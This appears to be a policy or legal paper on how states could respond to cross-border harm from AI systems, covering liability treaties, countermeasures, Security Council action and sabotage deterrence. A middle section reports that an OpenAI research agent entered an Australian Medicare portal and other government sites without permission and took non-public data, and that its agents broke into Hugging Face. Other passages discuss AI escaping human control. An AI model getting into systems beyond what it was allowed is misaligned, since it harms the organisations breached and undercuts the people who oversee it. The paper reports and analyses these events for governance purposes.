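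Canada's main legal basis was the 1972 Liability Convention, under which the state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. Canada had to show damage, which the treaty defines in terms of death, injury and harm to property, but did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless. It argued that radioactive debris had made land unfit for use, and in January 1979 it claimed C$6,041,174.70, mostly for the search and clean-up. The two governments settled in 1981 for C$3 million, about half of the claim and a fifth of Canada's total costs. The Soviet Union did not admit liability.

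Chernobyl did far more damage abroad than Cosmos 954, but no government brought an international claim against the Soviet Union over it. The Soviet Union had not joined either of the main nuclear liability treaties, so an affected country would have had to rely on general rules that the Soviet Union could dispute. The two 1986 treaties cover warning and assistance after an accident, but not compensation.

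A treaty for AI similar to the space treaty would make the affected state's claim in the invented case much easier to prove. Under absolute liability, the state would have to prove that the system caused the deaths, but not that the regulator knew of the risk or that the other government would have prevented the deaths by doing its duty. Bosnia could not prove that last point in its own case. The space treaty also holds a launching state liable for a private company's satellite.

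Home states would probably be reluctant to sign a treaty that made them absolutely liable for AI harm. When the Space Liability Convention opened for signature in 1972, governments themselves launched nearly all satellites, and the expected damage was small. Under an AI treaty, a government would have to pay for harm caused by private companies, with $12 billion at stake in the invented case alone. But it would also have a strong financial reason to enforce its safety law.

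*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the obstacles victims face when they rely on ordinary lawsuits. They must find a court with jurisdiction, and the court must decide which country's law applies. Standards of compensation differ widely, and some countries have weak courts or hardly any insurance market. For example, a company in South-East Asia might build a medical chatbot on a free American model. A patient who followed its bad advice could probably identify a local company to sue, but whether the American developer would also be liable is unsettled.

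Tran draws principles from nuclear, vaccine and financial schemes, including strict liability, shared funds and "channelling", which directs all claims to one party. In nuclear law that party is usually the plant's operator, so victims don't have to work out which supplier made the faulty part. Channelling would be harder for AI, because claims could reasonably go to the developer, the company that adapted the model or the hospital that installed it. Tran does not propose a specific institution and doubts that rival powers would agree on one soon.

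A shared fund could help cover damages that the developer can't pay. If the invented developer were worth $2 billion and twenty others had each promised to pay $500 million after a disaster, the total would be $12 billion, enough to compensate for the property damage but not the deaths. The United States has a similar pool for nuclear accidents, which would provide about $16 billion. The owners of other reactors contribute to it once the damage exceeds the operator's insurance.

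How the fund charged its members would affect safety. If every developer paid the same, careful companies would subsidise careless ones. If the fund charged each developer for its own expected damage, the hypothetical developer would pay $60 million a year until it installed the safeguard. This would give it a reason to install the safeguard before anyone died, but it would require an insurer that could see the test results and a home state that made membership compulsory. Tran raises a further objection to using public money as a backstop. Governments subsidise vaccine schemes because everyone benefits from vaccination, but it is less obvious why taxpayers should underwrite the risks of a private AI product.

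### An AI agent in an Australian health portal

In 2026 an AI system from the American company OpenAI entered Australian government computers without permission. The breach involved Medicare, the public health insurance scheme run by Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released on 23 November.

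On 18 June (19 June in eastern Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained access to a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports OpenAI's statement that the data included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records.

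OpenAI discovered this only after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July and it began reviewing earlier tests and training runs. By 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare incident. In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister. But the government received no formal notice until a week later, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

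OpenAI sent that notice by email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after OpenAI had recorded it. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia noticed it the following afternoon. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived, so Australia was responsible for part of the delay.

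Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, Australian time. Marles said the agent's dealings with three other websites appeared normal. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that, by the parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state government websites. OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

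Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney for the hearing, which Altman had declined to attend. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Kwon opened with an apology and admitted that OpenAI should have told the affected organisations much sooner. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it was better to warn people with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

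OpenAI's clearest omission was its late warning, which it admitted and the Australian government called inadequate. Kwon described the access itself as accidental. The public accounts do not show that OpenAI ignored a test result predicting this breach, as the developer in the invented case did. Australia's systems also failed to detect the intrusion, and Albanese ordered investigators to find out why.

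Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. A victim with good monitoring can start the warning process itself. Services Australia could not, so it depended on the company that had caused the problem.

None of these events was catastrophic. They provide evidence about whether developers give notice and whether governments can hold them to account afterwards, but not about when outsiders may intervene. They also suggest that a duty to warn needs a specified recipient as well as a deadline. A 24-hour rule would have required OpenAI to write in August, but an email to the same public inbox might still have taken days to reach a minister.

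A shared scale of severity would help too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, while Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to Altman. Both reactions are understandable, since little was taken but an AI system had got past a government's controls. Foreign officials who saw only the rating would have formed a very different idea of what had happened from those who saw only Albanese's response.

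### What Australia asked for, and from whom

Australia pressed OpenAI for information and an explanation, and Services Australia's security chief planned to ask the company not to publicise the breach without mutual agreement. That request is understandable while staff are still repairing a system, but it could delay warnings to others whose systems have the same weakness.

On 10 November Albanese published eighteen recommendations from a review of the incident, but not the review itself. His government accepted all eighteen. One is that the government consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. Another, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply if a company develops a model that behaves harmfully and "fails to take reasonable steps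 to prevent that harm". This would make a developer's omission a crime in its own right, much as Slabe proposed.

The review also suggests protecting companies that report incidents and near misses, as Australia already does to some extent for cyber attacks. This makes sense because fear of prosecution can discourage companies from looking for breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. But if the protection were too broad, a developer could ignore a known danger and then escape the consequences by reporting the resulting incident.

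The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, with a regulator able to impose large penalties. Neither would apply to the June incident. Australia's federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. That reason leaves open whether an offence occurred, although HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law.

Australia directed its public demands at the company rather than the company's home state, the United States. The accounts by Information Age, Bot Mutiny and The Straits Times do not describe a request to Washington or a claim that the United States was responsible under international law. Governments often raise such matters privately, so Australia may have done either without it being reported.

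According to the International Law Commission's commentary, invoking a state's responsibility means taking a fairly formal step, such as presenting a claim or starting a case, and a protest alone does not count. Under Article 43 of the Commission's articles, the injured state must notify the other state of its claim, and it may specify what conduct should stop and what reparation it wants. Albanese's message to Altman could not meet the notice requirement, because Altman does not represent the United States.

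A claim against the United States would have been weak in any case. OpenAI's conduct was not the American government's, so Australia would have needed to show that American officials knew or should have known of the danger. OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August. The Hugging Face break-in might have alerted American officials to the danger, but it happened in July, after the access to Medicare. The harm was also minor, and the general duty to prevent harm abroad covers only significant harm. The late warning is a better basis for complaint, provided that American officials knew about the breach before Australia did and had a duty to pass the information on.

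A treaty like the one Canada used could have changed this. Canada claimed the cost of locating the debris, although the debris had injured nobody. Australia likewise had to search its systems, take a portal offline and set up a task force. If an AI treaty had made home states absolutely liable and counted these costs as damage, Australia could have claimed them from the United States without proving that any American official was at fault.

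### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, the day after Albanese's announcement, the White House said the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI". The two countries also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

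The channel is meant for misunderstandings like the one the Dogger Bank inquiry had to clear up. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese infrastructure by accident, American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts that the intrusion wasn't an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called a hotline a step in the right direction but said it was unclear how either side would convince the other. A government that had ordered an attack would give the same assurance, so the caller would be more believable if they also offered logs, shut the agents down and let the other side check.

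The published statements on the channel between the US and China do not name the officials at each end or define an incident, so an unsafe test result might not count as one. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November a speech in which the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the two countries as establishing the channel. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November but announced no major breakthrough. They promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

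News coverage to late November does not report either government using the channel. Either might use it without announcing it, but Bessent's description suggests that it was not fully working yet. Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes that promise.

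Even a reliable channel between these two governments would leave out the affected state in the invented case, unless it were one of them. Australia is a close American ally and still learned of the Medicare breach from a company's email. Smaller states would do better with a system like those of WHO and the IAEA, through which any government can report and receive warnings. The bilateral channel's advantage is that the governments with authority over most leading developers have agreed to it.

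### Would a crisis produce cooperation?

The two nuclear treaties followed a disaster, and some researchers expect AI agreements to do the same. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that binding global rules are close to impossible for now because the United States has little reason to constrain its own industry by treaty and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models. A crisis could briefly make doing nothing worse than cooperating.

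Wilkinson and colleagues find that governments respond best to a crisis when they already have institutions, experts and monitoring in place. They do not expect a crisis to produce good rules by itself, so they recommend drafting treaties in advance, giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, preparing ways to shut models down and building private channels between experts. An agreed shutdown procedure would be the most valuable of these to the affected state, because it could save lives after the first hospital lost power.

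Chernobyl supports fairly well the argument that institutions created before a disaster help governments cooperate after it. The IAEA already existed, its members had written guidelines on notification before the accident, and the Soviet government wanted to repair its reputation. COVID-19 is less encouraging. Governments already had WHO and binding regulations, but they competed for masks and vaccines and took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement. Prior institutions therefore help, but they do not make governments cooperate when each wants the same scarce supplies or fears the blame.

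If an AI disaster were clearly an accident, the developer's home state might share information to show that it had nothing to hide, and other states would want the same help for themselves. If the cause were uncertain, governments might suspect sabotage and restrict information when engineers abroad needed it. The home state would also have a financial reason to withhold information, since its disclosures could support a claim for compensation. Negotiators of a warning treaty could reduce that problem by agreeing that a prompt warning is not an admission of liability.

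The incidents of 2026 were much smaller than the crises Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind, and governments' responses were limited too. Australia began writing national rules, and the United States and China agreed to talk. At the Shenzhen summit, according to VOA, Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The 3,000 deaths in the invented case might change an American president's mind, but a treaty negotiated afterwards would protect only hospitals in countries that had not yet been harmed.

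## Coercive measures and who may authorise them

Suppose the home state has ignored the affected state's warning, its request for the test result and its offer to share the cost of the safeguard. The affected state can still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as cancelling a state visit, ending aid or, if its trade treaties permit, keeping the developer out of its market. It needs a legal justification for any step that would otherwise be unlawful. The main justifications differ in who decides and in what must already have gone wrong.

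| Route | Who decides | Main condition | Could a negligent omission be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures | The injured state, at its own risk | The home state has breached an international obligation | Yes, if the omission is a breach |
| Necessity | The state that acts, at its own risk | A grave and imminent peril that it can avert in no other way | Yes, whatever caused the peril |
| Security Council sanctions | At least nine of the fifteen members, with no veto | A threat to the peace | Yes, if the Council calls it a threat |
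| Authorised force | At least nine of the fifteen members, with no veto | A threat to the peace that milder measures cannot remove | Legally possible but very unlikely |
| Self-defence | The state under attack, which must report to the Council | An armed attack | No |

### Countermeasures

A state takes a countermeasure when it breaks an obligation to another state to make that state keep one of its own. For example, the affected state might suspend its aviation agreement with the home state until the regulator enforced the safety law. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the aim must be compliance rather than punishment, so the measure should be reversible where possible and must end when the home state complies. The affected state normally has to ask for compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate first, although it may act at once if it would otherwise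 lose its rights. It may not use force, violate basic human rights or ignore diplomatic immunity.

A countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury, and judges consider the rights involved as well as the money. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from flying passengers on to Paris in a smaller plane after a change in London. The United States prepared to suspend some French flights to Los Angeles in response, and arbitrators accepted this. After Hungary abandoned a joint project to dam the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the river's water on their shared stretch in 1992. The International Court of Justice later held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

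A negligent omission can justify countermeasures if it breaches an international obligation. In the years before an AI system fails, the most likely breach is a failure to assess the danger or to warn others of it. A proportionate response would be modest, perhaps suspending an agreement to share research data. If the failure killed 3,000 people, the affected state could suspend trade concessions worth far more. That pressure could still save lives, since the developer might otherwise keep running the system without adding the missing safeguard.

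The affected state risks being wrong about the law. If a court decided that the duty to prevent harm abroad does not cover software, the home state would have breached no obligation, and the affected state might owe it compensation for the suspended flights.

Breaking into the developer's servers and switching the system off would be quicker than suspending a treaty, and many governments accept that a cyber operation can be a countermeasure. Blocking the system's network connection for a day would be easier to defend than deleting the model, because the developer could restore the connection. But a countermeasure excuses an otherwise unlawful act only towards the responsible state. If hospitals in a third country also relied on the system, the affected state could not justify the harm it did there as a countermeasure.

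A more basic problem for small states is that a large home state may barely notice their countermeasures. The International Law Commission left open whether other states may take countermeasures to help an injured state. Estonia's president said in 2019 that they may do so in response to cyber operations, and France took the opposite view the same year. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves although Russia had not attacked them, and lawyers still disagree about the legal basis. Governments are unlikely to be as united when an AI developer has failed to put a safeguard in place.

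### Necessity and the Torrey Canyon

A state can plead necessity even if nobody else has broken the law. On 18 March 1967 the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian-flagged tanker carrying about 119,000 tons of crude oil, ran onto a reef outside British territorial waters, between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. The captain had chosen a shorter and riskier passage to catch the tide at a Welsh port, and a Liberian inquiry blamed him for the wreck.

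A Dutch company tried for more than a week to refloat the ship and lost a man in an explosion on board. After the hull began to break up, British aircraft bombed the wreck from 28 March and set fire to the remaining oil. The British government gave no legal justification, saying only that the danger was extreme and that everything else had failed. The International Law Commission later cited the case as an example of necessity and said that no state had protested. Britain and France eventually recovered £3 million from the owners for the pollution.

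In November 1969, governments adopted a convention in Brussels that allows a coastal state to take the measures on the high seas that it needs to protect itself from grave and imminent danger of oil pollution after a maritime accident. The state must first consult the ship's flag state, unless there is no time. Its measures must be proportionate to the damage it faces, and it must pay compensation if it does more than is reasonably necessary. It does not have to prove that the captain was negligent, which would delay its response. The convention does not cover warships.

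In both the Torrey Canyon disaster and the invented case, a private operator was careless, the government with authority over it was far away, and the damage fell on another country. But Britain bombed a ship with no one aboard that lay outside any state's territory, so it set aside only Liberia's authority over a ship flying its flag. A data centre would probably have people inside, and bombing one on another state's soil would be a use of force against that state. Necessity cannot excuse a violation of the most basic rules of international law, such as the ban on aggression, and the 1969 convention applies only at sea. A closer parallel would be a developer that ran its system on an unmanned barge in international waters.

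Necessity could more plausibly cover a cyber operation, but the conditions are strict. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning the Danube dams, citing fears for its drinking water and wildlife. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but found that Hungary's fears were too uncertain and could have been dealt with in other ways.

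By that standard, a 1-in-200 annual risk is not imminent. The plea becomes much stronger once the system has begun to disable hospitals and the home state refuses to stop it. The affected state might then be justified in breaking into the developer's servers to shut the system down, unless its hospitals could disconnect instead. The state cannot rely on the plea if it contributed substantially to the danger, for instance by connecting every intensive care unit to a foreign system without testing it. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may still have to pay for the damage to the developer's business.

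### What counts as a threat to the peace

The Security Council can order measures that no single state could lawfully take. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it must first decide that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter defines none of these. In practice, members negotiate a draft resolution, and the Council finds a threat if at least nine members vote for the text and no permanent member votes against it. In 1995, the appeal judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that a threat to the peace is a more political concept than aggression, but that the Council must still act within the purposes of the Charter.

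The Council can find a threat to international peace and security even when there is no aggressor. On 18 September 2014 it unanimously determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat. The official death toll was then about 2,600, slightly lower than in the invented case. Members worried that the disease would cause unrest and undo Liberia's and Sierra Leone's recovery from civil war. More than 130 states sponsored the resolution, including China, which had argued six years earlier that a cyclone was not a matter for the Council. The change is easier to understand because the governments of the worst-hit countries had asked for help and the resolution imposed no coercive measures. It urged states to send doctors and supplies and to lift the travel bans that were isolating the region.

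The Security Council can also treat a state's failure to act as a threat to the peace. It did so in March 1992, when Libya had failed to show by concrete actions that it renounced terrorism and had not responded fully to earlier requests over two airliner bombings. Those requests included handing over two men suspected of bombing a plane over Lockerbie in Scotland. The Council then banned flights to and from Libya and arms sales to it. The Lockerbie case concerned deliberate murder, so it only partly supports action over negligence. But the Council could follow a similar sequence with AI, first asking the developer's home state to enforce its safety law and then, if the state refused, treating the refusal as the threat.

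Diplomats have discussed AI in the Council without agreeing when it would meet this test. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records a debate in September 2025 at which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told members that scientists still did not know how to design AI systems that would not harm people, and listed loss of human control among the dangers. Several speakers were more concerned with weapons, and Poland's president suggested that the Council write rules for AI in armed conflict. The American representative said the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, and described "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation.

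On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece said in a joint statement that AI affects the UN Security Council's mandate. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, notes that the four countries took no position on how to govern AI, and that UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in governing it.

The Council returned to the subject on 2 September 2026, in an informal dialogue on using AI to prevent conflict. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* concludes that the meaning of AI for Article 39 is still underdeveloped. It notes that governments designed the Council to respond to identifiable actors and conduct traceable to them. It also says that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new AI body, so it recommends regular briefings and a clearer account of how AI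 could threaten the peace.

The Ebola resolution suggests that the lack of an identifiable attacker is less of an obstacle than the Center's analysis implies. But the Council has never treated a possible accident as a threat because a test indicated a 1-in-200 chance of it each year. Members would probably want to see some harm first. After the 3,000 deaths, they could reasonably find a threat to the peace, especially if the affected state suspected sabotage and was preparing to retaliate.

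### Sanctions and the veto

The Council can impose sanctions under Article 41 once it has found a threat. It could order every state to stop selling computer chips to the developer, freeze the company's assets abroad or ban its executives from travelling. Article 41 also covers interrupting communications, so the Council could tell states to block the system's connections to their networks. That would protect hospitals everywhere without anyone entering the home state. A company under sanctions should be able to appeal, particularly when the evidence is a disputed probability. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the freezing of a Saudi businessman's assets under a UN terrorism list because he had no real chance to answer the accusations.

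Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto these measures by voting against them, but an abstention does not block a resolution. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it imposes sanctions or authorises force. The developer's home state could therefore veto sanctions or force if it is a permanent member.

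Other governments have tried to limit use of the veto. In 2001 the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS) asked the permanent members not to veto humanitarian action that had majority support, unless their vital interests were at stake. France and Mexico made a similar proposal in 2015. Both proposals concern mass killing, and a great power would surely call its AI industry a vital interest. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to discuss every veto, which at least exposes the state that cast it to criticism. The Assembly also claimed, in a 1950 resolution, that it can recommend collective measures when the Council is deadlocked. Under that resolution, it can recommend force only in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, not a mere threat to the peace.

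A home state without a permanent seat on the Security Council has less protection, though a permanent member may use its veto on that state's behalf. When China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Myanmar in 2007, they argued that the country's internal problems did not threaten international peace. That argument would be harder to make if an AI disaster killed people outside the home state.

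### Libya and the limits of a mandate

The Council can authorise force under Article 42 if it considers that sanctions would be inadequate or have proved inadequate. Its most important authorisation under the responsibility to protect (R2P) came in 2011, after Muammar Gaddafi's forces attacked protesters and rebels in Libya. In February the Council imposed sanctions and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. On 17 March, with Gaddafi's troops advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi, it authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out an occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, and Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained.

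NATO bombed Libya for seven months, long after the immediate danger to Benghazi had passed, and stopped only after rebels had captured and killed Gaddafi. Russia, China, South Africa and others complained that NATO had turned a mandate to protect civilians into a campaign to remove a government. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria, and the Russian ambassador cited Libya in explaining his vote. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the British government had failed to see that the threat to civilians was overstated. NATO's defenders reply that civilians could not be safe while Gaddafi's army kept attacking them. That is a serious argument, but it also shows how broadly the mandate could be interpreted.

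In *From ISIS to ICISS*, Philip Cunliffe (2016) compares Libya's collapse into civil war after the intervention to the outcome in Iraq, and notes that Islamic State fighters had captured the Libyan town of Derna by November 2014. China and Russia had withheld their vetoes, as ICISS hoped, so he thinks R2P's supporters cannot dismiss Libya as a misuse of the doctrine, as they did with Iraq. He also argues that R2P spreads responsibility for the aftermath so widely that nobody in particular has to rebuild. He may blame the doctrine for too much, since NATO's governments chose how to fight and when to leave. But his point about rebuilding also applies to AI. Outsiders who closed a major developer might leave hospitals, banks and power companies without software they needed, so the mandate would have to specify who would replace it.

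Libya is more useful as a warning about drafting than as a precedent for acting on negligence, because Gaddafi meant to attack his opponents. If the Council authorised all necessary measures to protect foreign hospitals from the hypothetical developer's system, a coalition could claim that this allowed it to seize the company, its data centres and its staff. A resolution that named the missing safeguard, required regular reports and expired after three months would leave less room for that claim. In November 2011 Brazil proposed closer monitoring of all authorised force, which it called "responsibility while protecting".

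### Could force stop copied software?

An attack could be legally authorised and still be unwise. Besides large-scale harm and proper authority, the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS) required any military intervention to have the right intention, be a last resort, use proportional means and have a reasonable prospect of success.

Right intention means that the main purpose of an intervention is to halt or prevent suffering. The commission thought a joint operation supported by the victims and the region was better evidence of this than a state's own assurances. The affected state would probably satisfy the test because it wants to protect its patients. A great power with a competing AI company would find it harder to show that this was its main purpose.

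Force is a last resort only if there are good reasons to think that milder measures would fail. Here the hospitals could disconnect from the system, the affected state could block its traffic, and the Council could order other states to do the same. A military response would have to wait until these measures had failed or clearly would fail, and very few situations would reach that point.

A proportional response uses the least force that will protect people. A large data centre may run payroll systems, clinics and emergency telephone lines as well as the dangerous software, so an attack on it could cut off those services too. If hospital controls depend on constant signals from the dangerous software, destroying it could even cause the shutdown that the attack was meant to prevent.

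The hardest test to meet is reasonable prospects, which requires a real chance of success and consequences no worse than those of doing nothing. ICISS accepted that this rules out military action against the permanent members and probably other major powers, because such action could start a much larger war. Software adds a difficulty that the commission did not have to consider, because it can be copied quickly. A model with 500 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up one terabyte, and anyone with access could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. If copies were running at ten sites, and an attacker knew of all ten and had a 90% chance of success at each, the chance of destroying every copy would be only about 35%.

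Military force is more likely to work before a model exists, when training it requires thousands of chips in a building that satellites can see. But at that stage nobody has tested the model, and there may be no missing safeguard to cite. In the hypothetical case, the system was already finished when the developer tested it. The remedy was a $40 million safeguard, which military force could not have put in place.

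### Self-defence and the "unwilling or unable" doctrine

Without the UN Security Council's permission, a state may use force only in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", in the words of Article 51 of the UN Charter. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, though the United States treats any unlawful use of force as grounds for self-defence.

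A computer operation that kills people can be a use of force, but lawyers disagree about whether an accidental one can be. Most writers on the subject think a state breaks the UN Charter's ban on force only if it intends to use force, usually against the state it actually hits. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues that a state breaks the ban if its conduct causes the violent effects, regardless of intention or negligence.

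Buchan's main evidence comes from mistakes with ordinary weapons. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its crew had an outdated map. Other scholars observe that China never specifically accused the United States of an unlawful use of force, and infer that the lack of intent mattered. Buchan replies that China called the bombing an attack and a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". He admits that the incident can be read in other ways, and so can Iran's complaint about the airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988. Iran said that even a mistaken identification would have been grossly negligent, which suggests that fault mattered.

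Buchan also argues on practical grounds that the ban should not require fault. AI systems do things that nobody intended, so a state whose air-defence system shot down the wrong plane could escape responsibility if fault were required. Victims would also struggle to prove what a foreign government had intended. He thinks the need to prove causation is enough to stop the rule from becoming too harsh. His argument is persuasive for holding governments to account for the weapons they deploy, but recent government statements support it less firmly than he suggests. Australia and New Zealand, for example, look at the "intended or reasonably expected" effects of a cyber operation. He reads "reasonably expected" as a question of causation, but it could as easily describe what a careful government should have foreseen.

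His argument would not give the affected state a right of self-defence in the invented case. The ban on force applies to states, and the developer's conduct does not count as its home state's. Even if a ministry had run the system itself, a breach of the ban need not be an armed attack. When the United States claimed self-defence for destroying Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice asked in 2003 whether Iran had aimed the earlier missile and mines at American ships in particular. It found no proof that Iran had, and a malfunction is not aimed at anyone.

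The home state's neglect brings to mind the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Its supporters say that a state may defend itself against an armed group on foreign territory if the government there is unwilling or unable to stop the group. In September 2014 the United States gave the UN this justification for attacking the Islamic State in Syria without Syria's consent. Several US allies have endorsed the doctrine. Mexico and Brazil have objected that it weakens the UN Charter, and the International Court of Justice has not accepted it.

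The "unwilling or unable" doctrine only helps to decide where a state may respond to an armed attack that has happened or is imminent. A company's carelessness is not an armed attack, so the doctrine does not apply even if the home state's regulator ignores its own law and certainly looks unwilling. It might apply if a militia took over the developer's system, used it to kill patients and continued while the home state refused to act. The affected state could then argue for a limited operation against the militia's access to the system, although many governments would still call it illegal.

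### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival powers to sabotage each other's AI projects whatever the law permits, both those that might escape human control and those that seek dominance. A state would start with espionage. It might then pay an insider to corrupt the training data, or secretly degrade the training process, much as the Stuxnet virus damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants would come next, followed in the worst case by missile strikes on data centres and a wider conflict.

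Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already exists, because data centres are easy to damage and very expensive to protect. They argue that this threat could slow a dangerous race without long treaty negotiations, since each government would hold back for fear of losing its investment. The part of their argument closest to negligence concerns loss of control. Even a state that wished nobody harm could expect sabotage if any rival thought its project an unacceptable risk.

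The legal objection is that a missile strike on a data centre is a use of force, and a risky training run is not an armed attack that would justify it as self-defence. Secret sabotage short of force might resemble a countermeasure, but a countermeasure requires an earlier breach of international law and normally a demand and a warning, and sabotage is unlikely to succeed if the target is warned. Hendrycks and colleagues base their case on what threatened states would do, and they may be right about that, but this does not make those actions lawful.

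Critics also fear escalation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments may reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage soon may strike quickly in a crisis, even if its fear is mistaken. Hidden cyberattacks make this worse, since a state can enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems are already compromised. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to prioritise safety, both alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race.

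To reduce the risk of escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to state in advance what they would sabotage and how, to build data centres far from cities, and to improve their cyber weapons so that they never need missiles. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary anyway. Inspections would help a government distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service, and rivals might eventually share off-switches. These precautions are sensible, but they need much of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to replace. Governments would also find it hard to announce a threshold for sabotage when nobody agrees how to measure the danger.

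*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a standoff of this kind is probably safer than an open arms race between countries, but warns that states could still cause a catastrophe by building AI systems that do not share human goals. Mutual threats may delay a project without making its developers more careful.

### Enforcement by treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, propose basing coercive measures on a treaty. Their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also require supervision of any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The United States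 and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council.

A member would notify the accused state of its complaint, and the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then order an inspection, and the accused state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up its chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". The draft says that self-defence under Article 51 may require states to act pre-emptively against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it would threaten everyone and could arrive quickly.

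In a conference version of the paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain that enforcement would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and that states could escalate to other ways of disrupting a forbidden project. They want to stop dangerous systems before training, because governments would otherwise also have to control every use of the finished model. This only partly addresses the problem of copied software, because by their figures the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. They would therefore also restrict research.

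The inspections and sanctions have a fairly firm legal basis among members, who would have agreed to them. The draft is meant to stop development everywhere, however, and non-members would not have agreed to these measures. A group of states also cannot create a right to use force by citing Article 51 of the UN Charter in a treaty, because the Charter prevails over any agreement that conflicts with it. The traditional test for striking first, which dates from a British raid on the American steamer Caroline in 1837, requires a need for self-defence that leaves no time to deliberate. A training run that might take months to produce a dangerous model would rarely meet that test.

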